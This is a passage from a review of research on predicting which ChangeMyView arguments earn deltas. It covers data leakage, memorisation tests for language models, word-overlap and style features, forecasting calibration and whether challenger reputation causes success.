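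Rescaling the outputs of Llama 3.1 70B with a small amount of data raised its F1 from 0.555 to 0.776 and improved its Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238, but its skill score was still −0.030. From the rescaled Brier score and the skill score, we can calculate that always forecasting the base rate would have given a Brier score of about 0.231. That score equals p(1 − p), where p is the base rate, so the base rate was either about 64% or about 36%. At 64%, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 0.78, almost the same as the rescaled model's. At 36%, an F1 of 0.776 would require forecasts that separate the outcomes well, which does not fit the negative skill score. It is more likely that the base rate was about 64% and that rescaling pushed nearly all the forecasts above the 0.5 cut-off, where they counted as "yes".

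### How a score can come out too high

Some text on the forum reveals the outcome because people wrote it after the delta. Posters can edit a post to announce that their view has changed, so a model given the edited version in the post-only task would see the outcome it is supposed to predict. Tan and colleagues removed marked edits and, for that task, also dropped every post containing the word "changed". When they assembled lines of argument, they left out the poster's reply awarding the delta and DeltaBot's confirmation of it. In a forecasting study, cutting a conversation at a random turn keeps the outcome out of the input only if the cut falls before the award.

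Scores can also rise because the same people appear in the training and test data. A model might learn to recognize the writing style of a poster who often gives deltas, then use that to predict the outcome of the poster's next discussion. When Tan and colleagues tuned their models for the paired task, they kept all pairs from one poster in the same fold (a slice of the training data). *Change My View?* keeps each conversation within one fold when it tests whether rhetorical strategies predict deltas, but a poster with several conversations can still appear in both the training and test data. Park and colleagues split their data by poster, although the counts discussed earlier leave some doubt about the validation and test sets. Overlap can be acceptable if a system is meant for people whose history is already available, provided that all the data it learns from predate the test.

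User history can leak information in a less obvious way. Park and colleagues cut long histories to at most 100 items, choosing items that resembled the comment that later won the delta. Nobody would have that comment in advance. They describe this step only for training and validation posts, so it should not raise the test scores directly, but it could make the validation scores too high.

Researchers can also overfit by checking a test set repeatedly and keeping whatever scores best on it. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues ran their paired-task models on the held-out pairs only once.

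### Has the model read the discussion before?

A language model could give the right answer from memory without evaluating the argument, a risk that the simple statistical models of 2016 did not have. ChangeMyView discussions and the 2016 corpus are public, so the model's training data may include a winning comment together with the poster's delta below it.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* describes a test of whether the model remembers the exchanges, using pairs from the 2016 corpus. The researchers remove identifying details from each exchange and ask the model whether the reply changed the poster's view. They do this once without naming the forum, and once with the same text plus a note that it comes from ChangeMyView and an explanation of how deltas work. If the forum's name helps the model retrieve a memory, its answers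 should improve in the second version.

The comparison can detect only some kinds of memory. A model that recognizes the wording of an exchange has the same advantage in both versions, so equal scores would not rule out recall. Higher scores with the name would not necessarily indicate recall either, because that version also explains what a delta is, which could help a model that had never read the discussion. Paraphrasing the exchanges would make recall harder, but it would also change the wording whose persuasiveness the task is meant to measure.

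Another approach is to test models only on material newer than their training data. *WorldReasoner* (2026), an event-forecasting benchmark, excludes a question for any model whose training cutoff falls after the question opened, and warns that models with recent cutoffs can otherwise look artificially strong. Every discussion in the 2016 corpus is too old to pass this filter for a current language model. The test posts that Zhang and colleagues took from 2023 and 2024 are also too old for the newest models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), which tests models on human-written puzzles, lists three models with stated cutoffs in June 2026.

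A lower score on newer material does not by itself show that a model had read the older material. *Puzzling-Bench* notes that recent puzzles could also be harder. The same problem would arise with ChangeMyView, where topics, rules and users change over time and the base rate may change with them. *I understand your perspective* uses the 2016 corpus because its human authorship is guaranteed. Recent discussions lack that guarantee, since a researcher cannot be sure that every challenger obeyed the ban on undisclosed AI use.

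## How much can be predicted from the wording of the post and the argument?

The wording of an argument predicts deltas better than chance, but not by much. Given two similar replies to the same post, only one of which won a delta, picking the one with the longer opening comment is right about 60% of the time. Models that use the wording of those comments reached about 65% in 2016, and published tests of newer language models have not clearly improved on that.

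### Length and word overlap

Tan and colleagues used logistic regression for their paired task. This method gives each feature of a text a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They trained the models on one set of pairs and tested them on the 807 held-out pairs. The simplest model used only the number of words. Another used a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not word order. A third used the overlap in wording between the argument and the original post.

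One measure of this was Jaccard similarity, which the team had also used to match the pairs. If A is the set of distinct words in the argument and O the set in the post, it is

J(A, O) = |A ∩ O| / |A ∪ O|.

The team also used the number of shared words, the share of the argument's words that also appear in the post, and the share of the post's words that also appear in the argument. They calculated all four measures for content words, for very common words such as "the", and for both together.

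Measures of word overlap can disagree. Suppose a post has 60 distinct content words. A short reply has 40, 12 of which also appear in the post, and a long reply has 100, 18 of which also appear in the post.

| Measure | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 12 | 18 |
| Share of the reply's words that are in the post | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Share of the post's words that are in the reply | 0.20 | 0.30 |
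| Jaccard similarity | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Winning arguments tended to share more words with the post than losing ones did, because they were longer, but a smaller proportion of their content words came from the post. They tended to match the post more closely in their use of very common words.

Length could explain some of this, since a longer text has more room for words that the post does not contain. Tan and colleagues checked this on the truncated pairs, in which both opening comments have the same length. The winners still shared fewer content words with the post. However, they no longer matched it more closely on common words and were less similar to it on every measure, so only the finding about content words holds both with and without truncation.

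On full opening comments, the bag of words was right in 59.6% of the held-out pairs, about the same as the word count. The overlap measures were right in 65.1%, and in about 64% when both comments had the same length. Adding the other features to the overlap measures made little difference.

Scores were higher when the models received everything the challenger wrote in the line of argument. The word count alone then reached 66%, and the overlap measures were about five points better. But length here partly reflects how many times the challenger replied, which depends on whether the poster kept replying.

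Tan and colleagues suggest that winning arguments use fewer of the poster's words because different content words can be a sign of new information or a new perspective. The speed-limit pair fits this explanation. The losing commenter questions the poster's term "reckless", while the winning commenter raises a danger the post does not mention, the difference in speed between cars. Another possibility is that weaker replies use more of their length to restate the post. Direct quotation does not explain the difference, because the team replaced quoted passages with a placeholder before counting words.

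The result also applies only to pairs that the team chose for their similar vocabulary. It does not mean that an argument on a different subject would do better, or that a challenger could win more deltas by replacing the poster's words with synonyms. Tan and colleagues say that they do not claim a causal explanation for any of their findings.

### Links, calm wording and hedges

Tan and colleagues also tested dozens of features of the argument's style, using a stricter threshold for significance because testing many features produces some differences by chance. Winning arguments contained more links than losing ones, both in total and per word, and the difference held when the two comments had equal length. They contrast this with the "backfire effect", the idea that contradictory evidence strengthens people's beliefs. Links are only a rough sign of evidence, though, because the models did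 not include the content of the linked pages.

Successful arguments also used calmer language. The researchers measured this with published ratings of how intense an emotion each word conveys. "Librarian" and "dull" are rated as calm, and "terrorism" as intense. The difference was small but remained when the researchers truncated the arguments, and successful arguments were calmer from the start.

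The evidence on hedges, such as "it could be the case", is weaker. Earlier research suggested that a hedge could hurt an argument by making it look less certain or help it by making it easier to accept. Hedges were more common in winning arguments, but the difference was no longer significant once the longer comments were truncated to match the shorter ones. This may be because longer comments simply contain more hedges. Hedges may also matter, but truncation can delete a large part of the longer comment and may have removed too many of them to detect the effect. Tan and colleagues warn against treating a feature that fails this test as a false positive.

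Other features are just as hard to separate from length. Winning arguments had more paragraphs, italics and bulleted lists. Winning opening comments had more positive words in total than losing ones, but fewer when both were cut to the same length. As a group, the style features lost much of their predictive power after this truncation, unlike the overlap measures.

### Which views look changeable?

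Before writing anything, a challenger might want to know whether a poster is likely to change their mind. Tan and colleagues found this much harder to predict. Their best model had an AUC of 0.54, only slightly better than chance, and people did no better than guessing.

Posts whose authors later gave a delta still differed in some consistent ways from posts whose authors did not. Authors who changed their view used "I" and "me" more, and "we" and "us" less. Their posts were calmer and happier, had more paragraphs, and used more words that suggest control, such as "completion". Words such as "anyone", "certain", "nothing" and "wrong" were associated with resistance, while "help" and "please" were associated with a changeable view. Comparative adjectives were more typical of changeable views, and superlatives of resistant ones.

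Tan and colleagues connect pronoun use with psychological research in which people became more open to opposing arguments after affirming their sense of self. Saying "I" may present a belief as personal, whereas "we" may spread responsibility for it across a group. But Tan and colleagues also cite research finding that more open people use "I" less, so the pronouns do not clearly support this theory.

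The low score is understandable because the model has no information about the arguments each poster receives. Everyone who posts has also agreed to be open to other views, so the most stubborn people are probably missing from the data. A model might more easily distinguish a ChangeMyView poster from someone who refuses to debate.

### Do newer models beat the 2016 features?

Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, gave four language models both arguments in each pair and asked which was more persuasive. They found that the models' choices depended more on the order of the arguments than on their content. The models chose correctly 78–85% of the time when the winning argument came second, but only 31–38% of the time when it came first. In random order, accuracy was 56–60%.

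The researchers then had each model rate the arguments separately from 1 to 10 and took the higher-rated argument as its prediction. Across five models, tested on the same 807 pairs that Tan and colleagues used, accuracy was 54–57% when the model received only the argument and 59–62% when it also received the original post. This fits the 2016 finding that the relation between post and argument is useful for prediction.

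In their main method, the model considers six persuasion strategies one at a time: attacking someone's reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. For each one, it writes a short analysis and then rates the argument's persuasiveness. Averaging the six ratings gave 60.6–62.8%. A small neural network trained on the ratings did better, at 61.3–64.5%. OpenAI's o3 gave the best result and was the only model for which the improvement over averaging was statistically significant.

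It is unclear why this helps, since several of the six strategies are ways of arguing badly. The method may work partly because it asks for six opinions on the same question, which evens out errors. Labruna and colleagues tested this by comparing the method with the average of six ratings from general prompts that were at least as long but did not mention the strategies. Naming the strategies improved accuracy by 0.1 to 5.2 percentage points on the four models they tested, so the strategies seem to help, but how much depends heavily on the model.

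Labruna and colleagues also divided the pairs into four broad topics. Most models did better on food and culture, and on religion and ethics, than on economics and politics. However, each topic has only 166 to 234 test pairs, so each score has a margin of error of six or seven points. Accuracy for o3 with the neural network was between 64% and 66% on all four topics.

The study does not test the 2016 features, but *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* tests them on 800 of the held-out pairs, which makes it the fairest comparison. In that paper's method, a language model first compares pairs of exchanges and explains how they differ. A second step groups these explanations into 29 features, such as concrete illustrations, structured rebuttals and confrontational tone. GPT-5.4 mini then scores each exchange on every feature, and a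 logistic regression learns which scores are associated with deltas.

| Method | Tan and colleagues, 807 pairs | Labruna and colleagues, 807 pairs | *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 60% | – | 59.3% |
| Word overlap with the post | 65.1% | – | – |
| Hand-built features from 2016 | – | – | 63.8% |
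| Language model picks the winner | – | 56–60% | 56.9% |
| Language model rates each argument, given the post | – | 59–62% | – |
| Strategy ratings and neural network | – | 61–64.5% | – |
| 29 features discovered by language models | – | – | 62.6% |
| Text embeddings | – | – | 61.6% |

(Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The ones in this test had 3,072 numbers per text.)

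In the fairest comparison, the 2016 features had the highest score, but the top scores are too close to show which method is best. With 800 pairs, the 95% interval around each score extends roughly three points either way. The 2016 features most clearly beat a language model that simply picks the winning argument, because those two intervals do not overlap. The 29 discovered features did about as well as the 3,205 from 2016 and are easier to interpret. Features related to evidence and cases were more strongly linked to deltas than features related to tone.

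The main test does not use all of the training pairs, which may have affected this comparison. A model with 3,205 features generally needs more examples than one with 29, so the 2016 features might gain more from the full set.

The comparison between Tan and colleagues and Labruna and colleagues is less reliable. Their best scores, 65.1% and 64.5%, differ by about five of the 807 pairs. But Labruna and colleagues in one place define an argument as the challenger's whole line of replies, and elsewhere refer to single messages. If their models received the later replies too, the harder comparison, in which word count alone reaches 66%, is the appropriate one. The 64.5% is also the highest of five models' scores on the test pairs, so it probably overstates how well that model would do on new pairs.

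None of these tests includes the strongest language models of late 2026, so a newer model might do better. Unlike the regressions of 2016, the models tested could follow an argument's reasoning, and their training data might have included the discussions, but they showed no clear improvement. None of the studies estimates how high a score is possible, and some of the "losing" arguments may have persuaded the poster without earning a delta.

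Results from other versions of the task do not belong in the table. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used 55 features of wording to classify single replies rather than pairs. Its dataset has 8,526 replies, twice the 4,263 pairs of the 2016 task, so it probably consists of the same pairs separated into single replies. The study divided the replies at random, so one reply from a pair could be in the training data and the other in the test data. The classifier using these features was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4o without training on the task.

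Judging a single reply is harder than choosing between two, so the 58.5% can't be compared directly with the 65%. If a model's scores for delta and non-delta replies form two bell curves of equal width, being right on 58.5% of single replies is equivalent to being right on about 62% of pairs, which is close to the other results. Gong and colleagues also found that signs of evidence, such as statistics and named sources, were associated with deltas.

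Studies of older neural models also used different tests. *Attentive Interaction Model* predicts whether a single comment will earn a delta and reports AUC on test data where 509 of 7,356 comments earned one. *What Changed Your Mind* (2020) ranks whole exchanges from the same debate against each other. A higher score in either study would not show that its model was better than the 2016 features.

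### Do stories and concessions help?

Some recent studies examine which kinds of argument are associated with deltas but don't test how well these predict the winner of a pair. The largest is *ARGUS*, which examines storytelling. In one of its examples, a poster says that "be yourself" is useless advice. A challenger describes trying to be the person each date seemed to want. The challenger understood the advice only after hearing it from parents, friends and finally a date. The poster awarded a delta and mentioned the story.

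Seven students labeled whether 620 posts and comments contained a story, and smaller groups rated features such as suspense. The students often disagreed about what counts as a story, so the researchers trained their classifier to predict what share of the students would say a text contained one. They then applied it to 963,253 comments from the 2016 corpus. Their regression adjusted for comment length and for differences between individual commenters and original posters.

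Each standard deviation increase in the story score was associated with 57% higher odds of a delta. Because deltas are so rare, the absolute change is modest. For example, a comment's chance of earning one would rise from 1.1% to about 1.7%.

When the researchers entered several features together in a regression, curiosity, which they define as information about past events that leaves the reader intrigued by missing details, had the strongest association with deltas. Each standard deviation of curiosity was associated with 82% higher odds of a delta, compared with 16% for suspense, 6% for the ordering of events and 3% for a focus on clear characters. Surprise was associated with 11% lower odds, but with 51% higher odds when the researchers recorded only whether it was present. They suggest that some surprise helps and more of it helps less. Overlap between the features could also explain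 the difference, because regression estimates can change sign when features are hard to separate.

Two earlier studies found weaker links between stories and deltas on the forum than *ARGUS* did. *ARGUS* uses a more detailed measure, which may explain the difference. But it also compares all kinds of comments, including brief replies deep in a thread that were not meant as full arguments. Such replies rarely contain stories or earn deltas. Adjusting for length partly addresses this problem, but the 2016 design addresses it more directly by comparing two substantial arguments against the same post. *ARGUS* does not report whether story scores would improve predictions on those pairs.

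*Change My View?* looks at ten rhetorical strategies, which a language model identified in each reply. Conceding a point had the strongest positive association with a delta (a logistic regression coefficient of +0.86), followed by empathy and rapport (+0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) had negative associations. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* similarly found that comments questioning someone's relevance or assumptions win fewer deltas.

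The model behind these coefficients also includes a language model's forecast of whether a delta will follow, and it allows the effect of each strategy to vary with that forecast. Each strategy's main coefficient therefore describes its effect when the forecast is zero, and the effect could differ when the forecast is higher. The forecasts are also made partway through a discussion, which is a different task from judging an opening comment.

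The results on evidence are mixed. Tan and colleagues and Gong and colleagues found that signs of evidence were associated with success, but in *Change My View?* logical reasoning and evidence had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.16). The categories differ, however. *Change My View?* groups data and statistics with analogies and appeals to logic, and it counts citing evidence and quoting sources as credibility, which had no clear association with success. It also warns that its labels may record a mention of evidence that the challenger did not use well. The 2016 link counts are cruder but more reliable, because a program can count links without interpreting them.

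### Shared values

An argument might also succeed because it appeals to something the poster cares about. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh tested this on 135 posts that each had at least one successful and one unsuccessful exchange between the poster and a single challenger. They labeled the values each person endorsed or opposed, then calculated the share of values mentioned by both on which the two disagreed. If both people mentioned the same five values and took opposite sides on two, their misalignment was 0.4.

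Misalignment between the post and the challenger's first comment did not clearly predict the outcome. Each standard deviation of additional misalignment was associated with about 10% lower odds of a delta, but the 95% interval ran from 26% lower to 10% higher. The association was stronger over the whole exchange, with about 32% lower odds. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh conclude that successful challengers increasingly emphasize values they share with the poster as the conversation develops, but did not find that these challengers moved far from the values they usually express.

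The intervals of the two estimates overlap, and the researchers did not test whether one association is stronger than the other. Successful exchanges were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6 for unsuccessful ones, which gives both people more chances to mention the same values. The researchers did not adjust for length because they think longer interaction may be part of how alignment develops. A more serious problem is that the second measure covers all the comments in the exchange, apparently including the one in which the poster awards the delta. A poster who has just been persuaded is likely to express values closer to the challenger's, so some of the alignment may result from persuasion.

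## What does the rest of the conversation add?

A comment's place in a discussion helps predict whether it will earn a delta. Challengers who arrive early succeed more often, and models that use the whole discussion identify the comments that earn deltas much better than models that use only wording. But some of that improvement comes from signs that the original poster is paying attention or has already started to agree.

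Conversation context includes a comment's position (when the challenger enters), the discussion's shape (who replies to whom, and how often) and its content (what people have already said). Position and shape are easy to count, but content requires a model that processes the text of earlier comments.

### Arriving early

Tan and colleagues took discussions with at least ten challengers and compared the challengers by the order in which they joined. The first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Experienced users might find new posts sooner and argue better, so the team repeated the analysis with first-time forum participants and found that early arrival still helped.

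Late comments may go unread because the poster has left or already conceded. Early challengers can also make the obvious objections first, which leaves less for others to add. A late challenger can see which arguments failed and how the poster answered them, but this does not seem to make up for arriving late.

Timing is much less useful for choosing between two similar arguments. In the paired task, a model that used only entry order was right in 54.3% of the training pairs, while one that used word count was right in about 60% of the held-out pairs. Few pairs compare one of the first entrants with one of the last, so the threefold difference rarely applies. The task also includes only discussions where the poster was still replying after at least three lines of argument had failed, so it excludes many posters who left early.

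### Long exchanges and crowded threads

In exchanges between one challenger and the poster, the chance of a delta rose with the challenger's first few comments. It then fell to about one in 3,000 at five comments, and none of the 129 exchanges with six or more earned a delta. Tan and colleagues suggest that some back-and-forth shows the poster is interested, while too much may be "futile insistence".

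The rise and the fall could occur if writing more had no effect. Challengers who wrote only once include everyone the poster ignored, whereas those who wrote again had usually received an answer. Challengers who wrote five times had usually failed to persuade the poster with the first four comments. A challenger therefore cannot use this pattern to decide whether to write another comment.

The collapse may also be partly an artifact of the data. About 3,000 exchanges reached a fifth challenger comment and only 129 reached a sixth, a drop that loss of interest alone is unlikely to explain. Dutta and colleagues, who used the same corpus, found no chain longer than 11 comments, including the original post. If the two people take turns, the challenger's fifth comment is the tenth in the chain and the sixth is the twelfth. A reply awarding a delta to the fifth comment would be the eleventh, but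 DeltaBot's confirmation would be the twelfth, beyond the longest chain they found. If the corpus leaves out deeper replies, it may be missing some late deltas.

The more challengers a discussion had, the more likely the poster was to award a delta to someone, but each additional challenger eventually added little. This leveling off would happen even if every challenger were equally persuasive. For example, if each had an independent 4% chance of success, 10 challengers would have a 34% chance of winning at least one delta, 20 would have a 56% chance and 40 would have an 80% chance.

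A larger group might help because it offers more varied arguments or because the poster feels outnumbered. People within a thread mostly discuss the same argument, so Tan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing threads with the same number of replies, from two to four. Threads with one challenger led to deltas more often than threads with several, so having more challengers does not seem to help by itself. The extra challengers may have added nothing or disagreed with each other, or weak opening comments may have attracted more of them.

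*Have You Been Convinced?* examines the structure of a discussion in more detail by mapping which statements support or attack each other. It uses 384 long threads about health, migration, climate and European integration. Language models split each thread into short statements and label the relations between them. The system then gives every statement a starting strength and updates the strengths repeatedly, raising them for support and lowering them for attacks, until they settle. If the strength of the poster's central claim has changed by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system predicts a delta.

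This worked poorly. The best version had an AUC of 0.56, while a logistic regression using four simple counts and ratios, such as the number of direct attacks on the central claim, reached 0.59. The system's best F1 was 0.57, but 53% of the threads had a delta, so predicting a delta for every thread would score 0.69. Two language models, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-oss 20B, were close to chance even when given the text of the discussion.

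Supporting statements often outweighed the attacks, even after the researchers tripled each attack's weight. Attacks deep in a long chain also lost most of their force before reaching the central claim. These are weaknesses of this system, so a better map of the argument might still be useful.

### Do earlier comments help a model?

Hidey and McKeown (2018), in *Persuasive Influence Detection*, used a neural network to model the order of arguments within posts and improved on earlier predictions. Guo and colleagues modeled the order of comments across whole discussions. They sorted each discussion's comments by time and trained a model to mark the ones that won deltas. They trained it on 5,000 discussions and tested it on 683, and about 2% of the comments had a delta.

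Their model uses three groups of features:

- Linguistic features describe a comment's wording, such as its pronouns, hedges and links.
- Contextual features include the comment's position, the length of the discussion and whether the author is the original poster.
- Interactive features include quotations, similarity to the post and to the poster's latest reply, and how positively the poster responded to the most similar earlier comment.

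Guo and colleagues compared a logistic regression, which scores each comment separately, with a conditional random field, which labels the whole sequence together. In the conditional random field, one comment's label can affect the labels of its neighbors. They also tested the word-overlap features from 2016. The table includes average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible cutoffs. For a random ranking, it equals the base rate, 0.02.

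| Model | Features | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Word overlap | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Sequence model | Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | All three groups | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Sequence model | All three groups | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Sequence model, discussion split into rounds | All three groups | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Sequence model with links between distant comments | All three groups | 0.70 | 0.14 |

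Most of the gain in AUC came from the features. With all three groups of features, the basic sequence model improved AUC by only 0.01 over logistic regression, though average precision rose by 0.05. The sequence model helped more when the features measured only word overlap, probably because those features contain no other information about the conversation. Contextual features alone had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for linguistic features. A comment's relative position had by far the largest weight, and later comments were less likely to win.

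Some of this information would not be available during a live discussion. The researchers calculated relative position by dividing a comment's place in the order by the final number of comments. In the version with the highest scores, they divided discussions into rounds separated by the poster's replies and measured position within each round. The poster awards a delta by replying, so the award can mark the end of a round. A comment's position in the round can therefore indicate how soon the poster replied next, and possibly whether the poster awarded a delta.

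The sequence also includes the poster's own comments, which are easy to classify because they cannot win deltas. When Guo and colleagues tested the basic sequence model only on comments the poster had answered, its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Much of its success on full discussions therefore seems to come from ruling out the poster's own comments and those the poster ignored, which is easier than deciding which of the answered comments changed the poster's mind.

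The results only weakly support the idea of cumulative influence that inspired the model. The version that links distant comments had the lowest AUC in the table, even though it should best suit cases like the random-encounters discussion, where it can connect Ella's comment with Bob's similar one. The researchers suggest that it did poorly because they fixed the links by rule instead of letting the model learn them.

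*What Changed Your Mind* tests whether the way an argument develops matters when the poster's words are left out. Its model receives only the challengers' comments from two lines of conversation in the same discussion, one of which won a delta. The researchers paired conversations with similar vocabulary and cut the longer losing ones so that both had the same number of turns.

For each comment, the model estimates which topics it covers and which style it uses, such as asking questions or citing statistics. It stores these estimates in a memory that it updates after every turn, then gives the conversation a single score. The model picked the winner in 75.1% of the test pairs, compared with 57.1% for a logistic regression on words and short phrases and 69.6% for the best of the existing memory models.

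The researchers also removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed. Accuracy fell to 70.7% without the memory and 71.3% without the topics, but only to 74.9% without the styles, so the topics helped prediction more than the styles did. Winning conversations had fewer strong topics, which the researchers take as a reason to concentrate on a few good points. They also had more pronouns and statistics and less quotation. Guo and colleagues likewise found that comments with quotations were slightly less likely to win.

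The difference between 75.1% and the 65% that Tan and colleagues achieved does not show that reading the conversation adds ten points, because *What Changed Your Mind* uses different pairs and matches each winning conversation with several losing ones. The researchers also split the data at random. If they split the pairs rather than whole discussions, the same winning conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, and a neural network might recognize it. The comparison with the version that has no memory is more informative, although recognition could affect that too.

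*Offer a Different Perspective* (Sia, Jaidka and colleagues, 2022) found little benefit from training a model on all the arguments in a discussion together. The model learned to rank successful arguments above unsuccessful ones made against the same post. Its AUC was 0.703 on familiar topics and 0.686 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.705 and 0.675 for the older *Attentive Interaction Model*, which relates a single comment to the post. Versions of the newer model built on the assumption that winning arguments are further from the poster's original view usually did better, which is consistent with the 2016 finding about word overlap.

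### Forecasting before the discussion ends

Dutta and colleagues tested their neural network partway through chains of six to eleven comments, giving it the first three comments, then the first four, and so on. Its forecasts improved sharply between the fifth and seventh comments.

The improvement may come from the additional argument, but it may also come from the poster's reactions. If the poster and a challenger take turns, the poster writes the fifth and seventh comments, and in some chains one of those could be the award itself. The results for complete chains also favor the second explanation. In a successful three-comment chain, the last comment is the poster's response to the argument. F1 was 0.85 for chains of three comments and between 0.73 and 0.80 for chains of four to ten, so a longer conversation did not generally make the outcome easier to identify.

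The midway forecasts in *Change My View?* follow a method from *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (Sicilia, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which was used to forecast outcomes such as whether a negotiation ends in a deal or an online discussion turns into personal attacks. A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome happens, so that about 70 of every 100 threads given a 70% chance of a delta end with one.

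Sicilia and colleagues point out that someone who predicts the average outcome for every conversation is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one conversation from another. The Brier score, described earlier, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell conversations apart. Before any correction, Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller 8B version both had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time.

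The researchers then rescaled the forecasts. In the version of this correction that Sicilia and colleagues describe, a forecast p becomes

p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)) / τ − β.

A τ above 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. With τ = 4 and β = −0.5, for example, forecasts of 0.89 and 0.22 for two threads become 0.73 and 0.55. The first thread still has the higher probability, but both now count as "yes" at a cutoff of 0.5.

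This rescaling improves the probabilities but not the model's ranking of the threads. In *Change My View?*, both the 8B and 70B models still did slightly worse after rescaling than a constant forecast of the average outcome. Sicilia and colleagues told GPT-4 the average outcome and rescaled its answers, and its Brier score on their eight tasks was 8.5% better than the constant forecast's. These are old models, and a current one might forecast deltas better.

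*Change My View?* then used the ten rhetorical strategies in three regressions. The first used only the strategies, the second added the language model's forecast probability, and the third also let the effect of each strategy depend on that probability. The third did consistently better than the second. The paper says that strategies "markedly" improve prediction but gives no Brier scores for these regressions, so the size of the improvement is unclear. It also warns that the same biases could affect the forecasts and the strategy labels, because a language model produced both.

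The study does not compare forecasts made early and late in a discussion or test the model without the earlier comments, so it cannot show how much the conversation added.

### Is the poster already changing their mind?

A poster's follow-up question can help predict a delta without causing it. Suppose half of all posters are open to persuasion. They respond to 60% of the arguments they receive with a follow-up question and give deltas to 10%. The other posters respond to 20% with a question and give deltas to 1%. Suppose also that asking a question has no effect on whether a particular poster is persuaded. Arguments that led to a question would still receive deltas 7.8% of the time, compared with 4% for the rest, because a larger share of them went to open posters.

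On the real forum, a poster who keeps replying may have been open to changing their view from the start, or may have begun to doubt it during the exchange. Either way, their replies help predict the delta, but getting the poster to write more would not necessarily make one more likely. The poster's openness might also explain why Park and colleagues made better predictions from the thread when they added a profile of the poster.

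The same problem affects the finding in *Change My View?* that concessions had the strongest association with deltas. A challenger may concede a point because the poster has just conceded one. The concession would then be a sign that the two were already moving toward agreement, even if it did nothing to persuade the poster.

*What Changed Your Mind* leaves out the poster's words, so a model can't read the poster's change of mind directly. The challengers' replies can still contain traces of it, because they respond to what the poster says. When a poster starts to agree, for example, a challenger may drop an objection or build on a shared point, and the model can learn from that.

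Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing comments made at the same stage of similar exchanges, using only what people had written by then. But two posters who write similar replies can still differ in how close they are to changing their minds. To find out whether the order of arguments itself matters, researchers would have to randomize it, so that open and stubborn posters were equally likely to read a given argument first.

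## Does a challenger's reputation cause deltas, and can the data show it?

Challengers who have answered many posts win deltas at a higher rate than newcomers. They may have improved with practice, or they may have argued better from the start. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues took challengers who had tried to change at least 16 views and divided each person's attempts into four equal parts, from earliest to latest. The challengers' success rate did not rise over time.

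Lasting skill is one remaining explanation. Another is that frequent challengers pick posts they can answer well. A third is that posters trust a challenger more because of the delta total beside their name, in which case reputation itself would cause deltas. But a challenger's total can only grow, so if every extra delta helped, success should have risen over these careers. Tan and colleagues also found no noticeable increase in success beyond four or five past deltas.

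Challengers could improve even if their success rate stays flat, because they may develop a "taste" for harder posts as they gain experience, as Tan and colleagues suggest. Suppose a new challenger answers equal numbers of easy and hard posts and persuades 5% of the posters with easy posts and 1% of those with hard ones, for an overall success rate of 3%. With practice, the two rates rise to 7.5% and 1.5%, but three quarters of the posts the challenger now answers are hard, so the overall rate is still 3%.

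### Do debaters improve with practice?

Wiegmann and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how many top-level comments a challenger had written and the share of those comments that won a delta. This seems to contradict the 2016 pattern. But they matched successful and unsuccessful challengers in their main sample on number of comments, and if they calculated the correlation from that sample, the matching would have removed most of any underlying relationship.

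They also tracked each challenger's success over their time on the forum. The success rate almost doubled among "average" challengers, who had won at least one delta but with fewer than 5% of their comments, and hardly changed among "good" challengers, who had won deltas with 5% or more. The researchers defined these groups by whole-career results, which makes the trend hard to interpret. For example, a challenger who leaves the forum soon after a first delta has a success near the end of their career, and so appears to have improved.

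Debate.org, a site where two people debate in rounds and other users vote, provides further evidence. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters’ Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, counted only votes from people who found a debater more convincing despite having disagreed with them beforehand. They rated debaters with Elo, a system designed for chess, in which the chance that A beats B is

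p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A debater rated 1,900 has a 36% chance of beating one rated 2,000. After each debate the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and the changes are larger when the result is less expected.

Luu and colleagues then checked how often people won debates that their final ratings gave them less than a 45% chance of winning. These upsets were less common late in debaters' careers, which the researchers took as a sign that skill changes. But a final Elo rating depends most on recent results, so late results would agree with it better than early ones even if nobody's skill had changed.

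The study's forecasts are better evidence. Features of a debater's past writing predicted the next winner about as well as Elo ratings did, and the two combined were nearly as accurate as a model that used the text of the debate itself. Giving recent debates more weight worked best, as one would expect if debaters change. But debaters on that site can choose their opponents, and those who accepted a challenge won nearly 59% of the time, so a better record may partly reflect choosing opponents well.

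### Why the correlation is not an effect

A challenger's delta total can help a model predict success if the two are correlated, whatever the reason. To show that the total itself causes deltas, researchers need to know what would have happened if the same person had posted the same argument with a different total. The corpus records only what did happen, and neither the original posters nor the challengers were randomly assigned to discussions.

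Challengers choose which posts to answer. Someone with many deltas may know a lot about tax law and answer only posts about tax, in which case their high success rate comes partly from sticking to a subject they know. Posters also choose which challengers to engage. If they reply first to well-known challengers, those challengers get more chances to persuade them.

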